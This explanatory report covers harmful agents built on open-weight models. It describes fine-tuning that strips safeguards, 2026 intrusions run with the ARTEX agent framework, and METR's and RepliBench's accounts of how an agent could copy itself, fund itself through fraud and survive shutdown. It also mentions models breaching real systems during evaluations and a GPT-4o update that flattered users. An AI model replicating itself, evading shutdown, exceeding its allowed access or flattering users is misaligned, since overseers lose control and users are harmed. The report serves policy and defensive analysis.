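# Responding to harmful AI agents built on openly released model weights

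## Open-weight models, agents and the points where they can be stopped

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the model, run it, alter it and pass on copies. Most people do ordinary work with such models, but some use them to break into computers or make illegal images. The problem is worse when the model runs inside an agent, software that lets it carry out long tasks with little supervision. An attack can then continue for hours without a person typing each command, and the model's developer has no way to shut it off. Governments, hosting companies and the owners of the computers under attack can still respond, but they disagree about which responses work.

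### How a model becomes an agent

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. For a leading model, the first and longest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation. Developing such a model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a set of files.

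Inference means running the finished model. A computer loads the weights into memory, combines them with the user's text and calculates a continuation, one fragment of a word at a time. This process does not require the developer's help or knowledge.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually with much less data and computing than the original training. It can add skills. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, by further training its earlier Kimi K3 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which are the training and filters that developers add to make a model refuse harmful requests.

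Filters run outside the model and screen its inputs and outputs. They work only where somebody chooses to run them, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Refusals trained into the weights take a little more effort to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments: Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Llama 2 is now an old model, and researchers have since worked on weights that resist tampering. Casper and colleagues nonetheless hold that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that tamper resistance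 can at best make removing them onerous.

A model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer connects it to an agent framework, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The framework sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and the model outputs a request to use one of them. The framework carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request. This loop runs until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

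Frameworks and models are largely interchangeable. On Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, Moonshot recommends its own framework, Kimi Code, but reports that the model scored 72.9 on Moonshot's in-house programming test with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Claude Code, rival Anthropic's framework. Taking one framework off the market would therefore hinder an attacker very little. Most frameworks are also dual use, because the loop that repairs a company's software can also probe it for weaknesses.

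### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often call downloadable models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets people use and change it for any purpose. For a model, the equivalent would include the training code and a proper account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition, and none supplied the information about data that the definition requires. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences and come without training code. Some models are fully open. Mozilla's chief technology officer cites a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

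The distinction has limited relevance to stopping a harmful agent, because an attacker needs only the weights and software to run them, and either kind of release provides both. Licence terms do not restrain an attacker who is willing to break them. The missing training data matters more to outside researchers, who want to know what a model learned before they judge how dangerous it is.

People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that closed models were still ahead of open-weight models by about four months on average.

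### Who can stop the agent

Take one attack, an agent that searches a company's network for a way in, and change only the place where the model runs.

If the model is closed, every request the agent makes to it passes through the provider's computers. The provider can check who its customers are, watch for signs of misuse, suspend accounts and update the safeguards for all users at once. It can also withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Closed models can still be abused. The MAIAM paper cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service. A suspended attacker can also open another account, but the provider has repeated chances to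 detect the misuse.

If the attacker has downloaded the weights and runs them on private machines, the developer sees none of the requests and has no account to suspend. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month and whose release the company could not have reversed. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would have the same freedom, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

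Many users of open-weight models fall between these cases because they rent computing power. Some pay a company to run the model for them, and that company can monitor and filter its use much as a closed provider does. Others rent servers and install the model themselves. The server company then knows the customer's account, payments and volume of traffic, but usually not what the customer asks the model to do. Either kind of company can suspend a customer, who can then run the same weights through a competitor.

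| | Closed model | Open-weight model, rented | Open-weight model, self-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the agent's requests | The provider | The host, if it runs the model; usually not if it only rents out machines | Only the user |
| Who can suspend the user | The provider | The host | Nobody |
| Who can update the safeguards | The provider, for everyone | The host, for its own customers, if it runs the model | Only the user |
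| What a suspended user can do | Open a new account or switch models | Move the same model to another host | The question does not arise |

### Why nobody can recall the weights

A recall would have to reach every copy, and copies are easy to store and run. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around 1 terabyte (TB), and that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. With some corrections, both statements are accurate for the models of late 2026.

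The largest models now exceed the first figure. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) called Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, the world's largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At four bits (half a byte) each, that many parameters would take up 1.4 TB. Moonshot stores most of them this way, but scaling factors and some parts kept at higher precision bring the download to about 1.56 TB, the size given by Lambda, which rents out GPUs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed in early November according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), has the same number of parameters.

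Other strong models are far smaller. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at about 445 gigabytes and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at about 156 when compressed. Even Kimi K3 fits on a 2 TB drive, and transferring it at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours.

Training a large model does not always take tens of thousands of chips. SnipVote's *Mistral’s new 1T model aims to leapfrog closed and open rivals* (2026), a machine-written digest of a TechCrunch story, reports that the French developer Mistral used 4,000 GPUs to train Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model whose weights it released in October.

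The very largest models need more than "a few" GPUs. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the widely used free inference program vLLM, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits in one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the earlier B200s. The *Kimi K3* guide for SGLang, a competing program, lists configurations of 16 H200s or 32 H100s, which are older still. A cluster of this size is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the one that trained the model, but it is not slow. On sixteen recent GPUs, vLLM produced 118 word fragments a second for a single user, and 370 with a helper model that drafts text ahead.

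Few individuals own such a server, so an attacker who wants the strongest open model will often have to rent one, and the company renting it out can refuse. Smaller models make renting less necessary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, would fit in the memory of a single B300. It is also a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the model's weights for each fragment of text. Software can keep the unused weights in a computer's ordinary memory and load them when needed, though this makes the model slower.

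Hosting sites can delete their copies of the weights, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual users, but copies on private drives would remain. No one could prove that every copy was gone, because verifiable deletion of weights is, according to Barnett, an unsolved problem.

### From download to intrusion

Suppose a criminal group wants to enter a hospital's network with an agent, copy the patient records and demand payment. Somebody could intervene at five points between the publication of the model and the theft of the records: release, distribution, computing, the network and the target.

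The first point at which a harmful agent can be stopped is the release of the weights, which is decided by the developer or by a government with the power to require tests or forbid publication. Once the weights are public, they can only make that decision for the next model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Such an interval lets a developer observe how people use a model before giving up control of it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company also cut hacking data before it published the weights. It is uncertain how much this helps. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from training data can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, but Casper and colleagues consider it an open question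 whether such filtering can limit skills as closely related as attacking and defending computers. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, also notes that a company may freely publish a model that a competitor would consider too dangerous to release.

The group now needs a copy. It can download the original from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, where Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the few commands needed to install vLLM and start the model. It can also look for a version of some open model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Hugging Face can remove such versions under its terms of service, and GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, can do the same with an agent framework built for crime. After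 a takedown, a determined group will look for the files elsewhere.

The group then needs hardware to run the model. If it rents sixteen GPUs, the cloud company can ask who is paying, investigate a complaint and close the account. Chip makers and export-control authorities can influence who obtains the hardware in the first place. Barnett proposes that governments require chips that attest to their own location, and would steer small buyers towards cloud services instead of direct sales. No supplier can cut off a group that already owns a server or runs a smaller model on hijacked machines.

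The framework need not run on the same computer as the model, or in the same country. Its commands travel to the hospital across several internet providers' networks, perhaps through relays that hide where they began. Providers can block addresses, domain registrars can suspend the agent's domain names, and email or payment companies can close its accounts. All of them first have to distinguish the agent from lawful traffic. Tracing is still immature, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models and their actions among the things researchers have yet to develop.

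The hospital itself is the last point where the agent can be stopped. Its staff can install security fixes, require a second proof of identity at login, watch for intruders and disconnect a compromised machine, and its software makers can repair the flaw the agent was going to use. These measures also work against human attackers and closed models. Bengio and colleagues rate plans for responding to cyber incidents as relatively mature, but they find little concrete evidence of how well most such protective measures perform against AI.

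The later harmful agents are stopped, the more people have to act, from a single developer at release to every organisation with something to protect at the target. Later measures also restrict lawful users of the model less, since withholding the weights denies them to everyone, while repairing a vulnerable server hinders only intruders.

Some people think developers should withhold the weights of models with dangerous abilities, and that the law should require this if necessary. Others would place the main duties on the companies that host models, rent out computing power or sell chips. A third group wants network operators and online services to cut off agents that cause harm. A fourth would focus on protecting the targets, using defensive agents to find flaws and detect intrusions before attackers can take advantage of them. Those who want weights to stay open argue that researchers,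 small companies and defenders gain more from access than the public would gain from restrictions.

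## Two threats: people directing agents, and agents that copy themselves

In the hospital attack imagined above, a criminal group picks the victim, starts the agent and collects the ransom. Much of the writing on harmful agents is instead about autonomous replication, in which an agent obtains computers, copies its own model onto them and keeps running without human help. In the autumn of 2026, people directed agents against hundreds of organisations around the world, but the evidence about replication still comes from tests.

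### A security tool published in July

Companies often pay specialists to break into their networks and report how they did it, which is called penetration testing. ARTEX is an agent framework that automates this. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the framework divides the work among several agents, which survey the target, look for a way in and copy out data with little further instruction. ARTEX needs a separate model to run. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), users can connect it to closed models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, or to DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi.

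According to the FBI, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, though *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August. The FBI traces malicious use back to at least August, so attackers began using the tool within weeks. The developer said that it was for learning, research and authorised testing, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but other people already had copies.

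### The South Korean breaches

Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October, according to Vehent's *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026). Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank were among them. According to the FBI, the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The attackers also took credit card details, and some systems went down, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which relays reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer.

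The attacker got in through systems other than the banks' main applications. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) lists two of them: a service brokers use to check on loan applications, and a system that lets a bank's employees work from their phones. Vehent writes that both had a type of access-control flaw that security engineers have been reporting for twenty years. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding such neglected systems. An agent can check every supplier portal and half-forgotten service a bank owns, tedious work that a human intruder might skip.

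The intrusions were also hard to detect because the requests came from dozens of addresses in several countries and, as Vehent notes, no single request looked abnormal. Only the pattern across many requests revealed the attacker.

The American security company CrowdStrike identified the tool because the attacker had carelessly left folders open to the internet. The folders contained ARTEX configuration files and records of sessions in Anthropic's Claude Code. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (7 October 2026) linked the campaign to several servers, including the attacker's main base in Hong Kong and another that ran ARTEX.

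CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Part of its reasoning was that ARTEX comes from China, which is weak evidence, since anyone could download it. The Chinese-language instructions in the files are better evidence. In one session the attacker asked for help with the CV of a 26-year-old security researcher with a degree from a university in Guangdong. The CV may have been the attacker's own, but *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike could not confirm the connection. The motive is not certain either. The attacker asked about marketplaces for stolen Korean data, but BleepingComputer found in the records no specific plan for making money.

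### Microsoft's report on Storm-0940

On 21 October Microsoft described a larger campaign by a more experienced group. *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (Microsoft, 2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, the company's provisional name for a group aligned with the Chinese government. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) adds that the group has been active since 2021 and mostly steals data. Since September the group had broken into organisations in government, aerospace, defence, finance, manufacturing, technology and energy.

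Its best-known victim was ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The company's Cloud Backup service protects customers' data in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so customers give it standing access to their accounts. The attackers stole the service's credentials and used them to reach the customers, an approach known as a supply chain attack. ConnectWise had to shut down several services.

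Microsoft reported that the attackers made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, and that more than 111,000 attempts failed on 11 October alone. These figures are weak evidence about the role of AI, because an ordinary script can try passwords just as quickly. They are also a poor measure of success, because nearly 98 per cent of the activity Microsoft recorded consisted of responses from accounts that had locked the attackers out.

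The time from choosing a target to gaining privileged access (an administrator's powers) is more informative, and in several cases it was less than three hours. Getting that far normally takes a series of decisions, such as what to try first, what an error message means, and which newly found credentials might work elsewhere. An agent can make these decisions in seconds and pursue several routes at once, at night or on a holiday. Even so, Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed, though the group obtained lasting privileged access at many organisations.

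People were still involved in the ConnectWise attack. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security company Huntress, examines the company's own records of the attack. It finds them consistent with Microsoft's view that an AI agent drove the attack, in the form of scripted tools steered by an operator.

It is unclear how many customers' systems the attackers got into. The FBI's alert of 13 November describes access to more than 2,250 "tenants", the separate areas in which customers keep their accounts and data. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the same alert six days later, describes "attempted sign-ins" to that many tenants. Most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, so the attackers may have entered far fewer tenants than they tried to, and 2,250 is safer as a count of organisations targeted than of organisations harmed.

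Microsoft connected the attack to Storm-0940 by comparing internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with addresses from its own investigations. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry denied any knowledge of the incidents.

### The European Commission

The day after Microsoft's report, the European Commission detected an attack on its systems. It confirmed the attack internally on 26 October and told the public on 19 November, after press reports. The incident reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

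The response may have caused some of that disruption. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution and later restored most of them, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The Commission's spokesperson said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand. He would not say who was responsible, how large the attack was or whether it had ended.

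The Commission has said only that the attackers used a publicly available AI tool. POLITICO identified the tool as ARTEX, citing CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service. The identification is plausible but rests on one news outlet's account.

### The warnings of November

In its alert of 13 November, the FBI listed victims in ten sectors, including banks, hospitals and law firms, and warned that people with minimal technical skill could now run complex attacks on several targets at once. It also said that ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which can set off alarms, but that defenders may have little time to act on them. In some cases, though, the FBI observed that victims' security software had blocked attempts to spread from one machine to others.

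The alert came out during a run of failures at large American services, including Microsoft 365, several banks and the air traffic system. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found that officials had linked none of these outages to ARTEX, though the timing made it easy to suspect.

On the same day, Amazon described groups connected to China that used ARTEX to steal the keys customers use to pay for AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to pay for the inference they needed for further thefts. Amazon also reported a campaign in which attackers used live deepfake video to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

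The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed on 24 November with *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some caused downtime, and others left the attackers with access to a network for later use, according to Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026). AI companies and governments had been predicting such a rise for months, but as late as 22 September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that nobody had yet observed an increase in attacks to match the record number of security fixes that software makers were issuing.

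The NCSC named five frameworks besides ARTEX: Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. It expects particular tools to come and go. It also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

This is compatible with the FBI's warning about unskilled attackers, because the agencies are assessing different things. The NCSC is asking whether the agents can do anything that a competent intruder could not, and so far they cannot. The FBI is concerned with how many people can now do what a competent intruder does, and against how many victims at a time. Attackers can reach more victims without any new techniques.

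On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to agent frameworks in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. People still choose the targets and supervise the agents. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't name victims or give the number of incidents. Press accounts of the NCSC's "marked rise" don't give a figure either. There is good evidence that these attacks are happening and that they increased in the autumn, but not of their share of all cybercrime.

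### Which models the attackers used

Vehent argues that the ARTEX attackers did not need the best models, since they used mid-tier ones with open weights. He considers this the most important fact about the campaigns for defenders. He contrasts them with earlier cases in which AI companies stopped attackers. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks, and Anthropic shut down a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. All these successes depended on the attackers being customers of a company that could cut them off, and attackers who run open weights privately have no such provider.

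The evidence supports the first half of this argument better than the second. CrowdStrike's files from the South Korean case show that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in additional Claude Code sessions. The FBI examined ARTEX installations under attackers' control and found Chinese models in most of them, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. It gave three reasons: the models are capable enough, they are cheap, and they did not visibly resist requests presented as penetration testing. Given that lack of resistance, many attackers would not need to remove the safeguards.

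But the South Korean attacker probably did not run DeepSeek privately. Bot Mutiny quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek via" a reseller, a business that buys access to models and sells it on. If so, the attacker was still a customer, though indirectly, and either the reseller or whoever ran the model could have ended the access. The NCSC allows for both routes, attributing the low cost of the attacks to frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which software sends requests to a hosted model.

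The South Korean case involved resellers, which can also offer closed models, so it is weaker evidence against open weights than it first appears. Open weights could still have made a difference, because a reseller that DeepSeek cut off could have run the downloaded model on rented servers.

Headlines about "Claude agents" can mislead readers about Claude's role in the case. The attacker used the Claude Code framework, but in at least some sessions the model behind it was GLM or Grok. Bot Mutiny notes that the report does not establish which model powered the other sessions.

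Less is known about the models used in other attacks. In reporting Microsoft's findings, Greig does not say which model Storm-0940 used. A week after Microsoft released those findings, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a group that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Security companies name groups independently, so VAPOR PANDA and Storm-0940 could be the same group, but that would be a guess. Nobody has publicly named the model used in the Commission attack.

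| Attack | Who was behind it | Model | How the attacker reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Unidentified, probably a Chinese speaker | Mainly DeepSeek v4.1-flash; also GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | DeepSeek probably through a reseller |
| ConnectWise and Storm-0940's other targets | A group aligned with the Chinese government | Not named | Not known |
| VAPOR PANDA's targets | An espionage group | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Not known |
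| European Commission | Undisclosed | Not named | Not known |
| Theft of keys to AI models | Several groups linked to China | Not named | Stolen keys |

Attackers sometimes run open-weight models themselves. Vehent cites Google's threat researchers, who saw a group linked to China install them in cloud accounts it had broken into. The victim then pays for the computing, though the cloud company could still notice the unusual use of its machines.

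### How an agent could replicate

In every case so far, somebody wanted the attack to happen. In 2024, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered what would happen if nobody wanted an attack. Its "rogue replication" threat model describes a population of agents that support themselves outside anyone's control. The agents would have to do four things.

Agents that copy themselves would need computing power. An agent could rent servers, which means opening accounts and often passing identity checks, or it could break into other people's machines. Both are easier with a smaller model because it needs fewer GPUs.

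To copy itself, an agent would also need its model's weights. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal them from a well-guarded company. An agent running on an open-weight model could download them, then do the routine work of setting up the copy and its framework. An agent that accesses its model through a reseller does not replicate by starting a second session, because both sessions end when the reseller stops serving them.

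The third requirement is money to keep renting computers. Agents might earn it through legitimate online work, but METR paid particular attention to fraud, such as emails that trick a company into paying a false invoice. Criminals already earn large sums this way, and even a small share of that would pay for a lot of computing.

Finally, the agents would have to survive attempts to shut them down. A single server is easy to switch off once somebody finds it, so METR imagined agents spread over many hidden groups of machines, in different countries and under different names. If one group were shut down, the rest would keep running.

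METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication once models were capable enough, but it was less sure how much harm replication would add. If a model can run a profitable fraud by itself, human criminals can use it to run the same fraud, and they will probably start sooner. Rogue agents would have to compete with those criminals for victims and hardware, while police and security companies were already working against both. Replication could still do harm, but this argument suggests that agents under human direction would become a serious problem before many agents were sustaining themselves.

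### What tests have measured

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the copying step alone. They gave each model control of a computer that already held its weights and told it to make a working copy. In results from 2025, 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including some open models small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers did not test whether the models could find a new machine, pay for it or avoid discovery, or whether they would copy themselves without being told to.

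RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covered more of the replication process. It divided replication into obtaining weights, obtaining resources, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running, and tested these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups when allowed ten attempts at each task, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

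The institute concluded that those models posed no credible threat of replicating by themselves, but were improving quickly. In December 2025 it reported that the success rate of leading models on its replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. It still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Replication takes several steps, and an agent that succeeds at each of four steps 60 per cent of the time, independently, completes all four only 13 per cent of the time. But an agent that can retry, or that has many copies trying at once, does not need a high success rate.

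These results come from models that are now at least a year old, so their failures are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. For example, identity checks were one of the main obstacles in RepliBench. Amazon has since seen criminals use deepfakes against such checks with ARTEX, though an agent copying itself would have to do this without human help.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, as Martin reported in September. In most cases they got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Their developers had not meant to test them on these systems, so an agent can break into a system that nobody intended it to attack. But replication also requires an agent to copy itself to the system and keep itself running there, and Martin does not describe any model that did this.

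### Whether it has happened outside a test

The published accounts of the 2026 attacks describe no case of autonomous replication, but they do describe several of its components, all directed by people. The group that installed open-weight models in its victims' cloud accounts had obtained computing power and copied the weights. The groups that Amazon observed had used their operation to pay for its own inference. If somebody combined the two and stopped supervising, the result would come close to METR's description.

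The absence of a known case is moderately reassuring. A large population of agents would need thousands of GPUs and a steady income, and somebody would probably notice the unpaid bills, fraud victims and odd traffic it would leave behind. A few copies on hijacked machines would be much easier to miss, particularly because investigators might mistake their activity for an ordinary criminal's.

### Why it matters who is in charge

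An operator leaves traces that have little to do with AI. The South Korean attacker rented servers, probably had an account with a reseller, left session records in public view and may have typed in part of a CV. Investigators can follow payments, ask hosting companies for customer records and wait for the stolen data to appear for sale. If they find the person, they can make an arrest, which will probably stop that person's attacks.

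Arrest is less likely when a group works for a government, and China is unlikely to hand over the members of Storm-0940. Other governments can still impose sanctions, expel diplomats or threaten to retaliate. These measures may not work, but there are at least people behind the attacks who could be deterred.

A replicating agent may have no such person behind it. Someone must have started the first copy, and a court could hold that person responsible, and perhaps also a company that released the model negligently. But neither judgment would stop the copies, and sanctions and the fear of prison would not deter them. Responders would have to find and disconnect the machines, close accounts, block traffic and secure the systems that the agents could still enter. RAND, an American research organisation, has examined a worldwide internet shutdown as a response to an extreme case of this kind.

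Some measures are useful in both situations. A patched server keeps out an agent whether or not a person is directing it, and a cloud company can close an account without establishing whether a person or an agent opened it. Withholding the weights of a dangerous model would deny them to criminals and also remove the easiest way for an agent to obtain a copy of itself. Criminal investigation is much less useful once an agent can keep running without its operator. Arresting the operator may give the police a list of servers, but they still have to reach every server that is running a copy.

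## The case for restricting release

Police can arrest the person who runs a harmful agent, and a cloud company can close the account that pays for it, but neither can withdraw the copies of the model that other people already have. People who want to restrict release therefore want the main safeguard to be the decision whether to publish, made while the developer still holds every copy. Some would give that decision to a government. Others would leave it to the developer, provided it first tests the model in ways that account for how other people will modify it.

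### Why Barnett thinks release is almost impossible to reverse

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He does not call for an immediate halt. He is concerned about models he calls catastrophically dangerous, which could cause catastrophic harm themselves, substantially help someone build another model that could, or do either after someone modified them.

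Barnett begins with training, which is fairly easy for governments to watch because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Under the plan he considers, states would ban training above a set amount of computing and monitor the large clusters. People could keep using existing models, because he does not count those as catastrophically dangerous.

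Inference is much harder to monitor than training because it needs far fewer chips. To stop people using a finished model, a government would have to find and monitor every cluster large enough to run it. It would also need a way to recognise forbidden work on those machines, or to check that they ran only approved models.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Someone might extract a copy despite tamper-proof records, and the developer could do so most easily.

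Publishing the weights removes the remaining options for containing a dangerous model. While one company holds the model, a government can at least put that company under surveillance. If the company has shared the weights with a small group, the government might still stop them from spreading further, but it could not be sure of doing so. After publication, thousands of unknown people have the model, and if it can run on a cluster that nobody monitors, Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop them from using it.

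He lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers four of them reversible, including the political influence of AI companies, and six difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips. He rates the other five "almost impossible" to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and the release of one that can survive without human help.

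Finally, Barnett recommends that governments act before the evidence is clear. Nobody knows how capable a model must be for its release to be catastrophic, and governments may recognise the limit only after a developer has passed it. If a government holds back a model that turns out to be harmless, it can allow the release a few months later, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one.

Hardly anyone disputes that publishing model weights is irreversible, including Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models. But an irreversible release may do little harm, so irreversibility alone does not determine which models to withhold. Barnett's argument is about models more dangerous than today's, and he would let people keep using the models that ran the agents that broke into South Korean banks. Withholding models like those would need a different argument that compares the crimes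 they make easier with the good they do.

Barnett's ratings also support restricting development, not only release. He considers developing a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse as well, since someone could steal or secretly keep the weights. On this view, the safest time to intervene is before training, and withholding a finished model's weights is a fallback.

### Staged release and licensing

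The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published in August 2025, describes a range of options between keeping a model secret and publishing its weights. In a staged release, the developer might first give the model to a few trusted testers, then offer it to the public through its own service, and publish the weights last. The developer watches how people use the model at each stage and can turn back at any point before publishing the weights.

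Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in the summer of 2026, citing the model's dual-use risks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected security companies tested the model in controlled settings before Z.AI offered it more widely as a service. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The main benefit of staging a release is time. Defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has it, and the developer may find a reason not to publish. Staging does not make the model less useful to a criminal once the weights are out, so CrowdStrike's discovery of GLM-5.3 in the South Korean attacker's session records by early October does not show that the staging failed.

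Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and for Z.AI itself. Their framework sorts models into three zones before release.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with precautions by the developer and by hosting sites | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers a hosted service while it considers publication |
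| Red | Unacceptable, for example because the model gives too much help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Suspends or postpones publication until it has evaluated the model again |

The treatment of moderately risky models, the yellow zone, differs most from the usual treatment of closed models. A company can release a moderately risky closed model and rely on its control of the service. Publishing the weights ends that control, so Tse and colleagues place the precautions before publication. They accept that if a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can do little and other organisations will have to respond.

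The framework is voluntary, and the developer decides which zone its own model belongs in. A company that expects publication to win it customers has a reason to choose the green zone, and most of the harm from a wrong choice will fall on other people. This is the main argument for giving the decision to a public authority.

The US government considered how to restrict the release of model weights in 2024. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes several kinds of restriction. The government could forbid wide distribution of some weights, license the companies that receive them, require staged release, or have an agency review and approve each release.

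NTIA also said that restrictions would make it harder for outsiders to examine advanced models, slow research into their safety and push investment towards countries with looser rules. Restrictions might also be unconstitutional in the United States, where some courts have treated source code as speech under the First Amendment. Several organisations told the agency that weights deserve the same protection, although at least one legal scholar disagrees.

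### Testing the model an attacker would have

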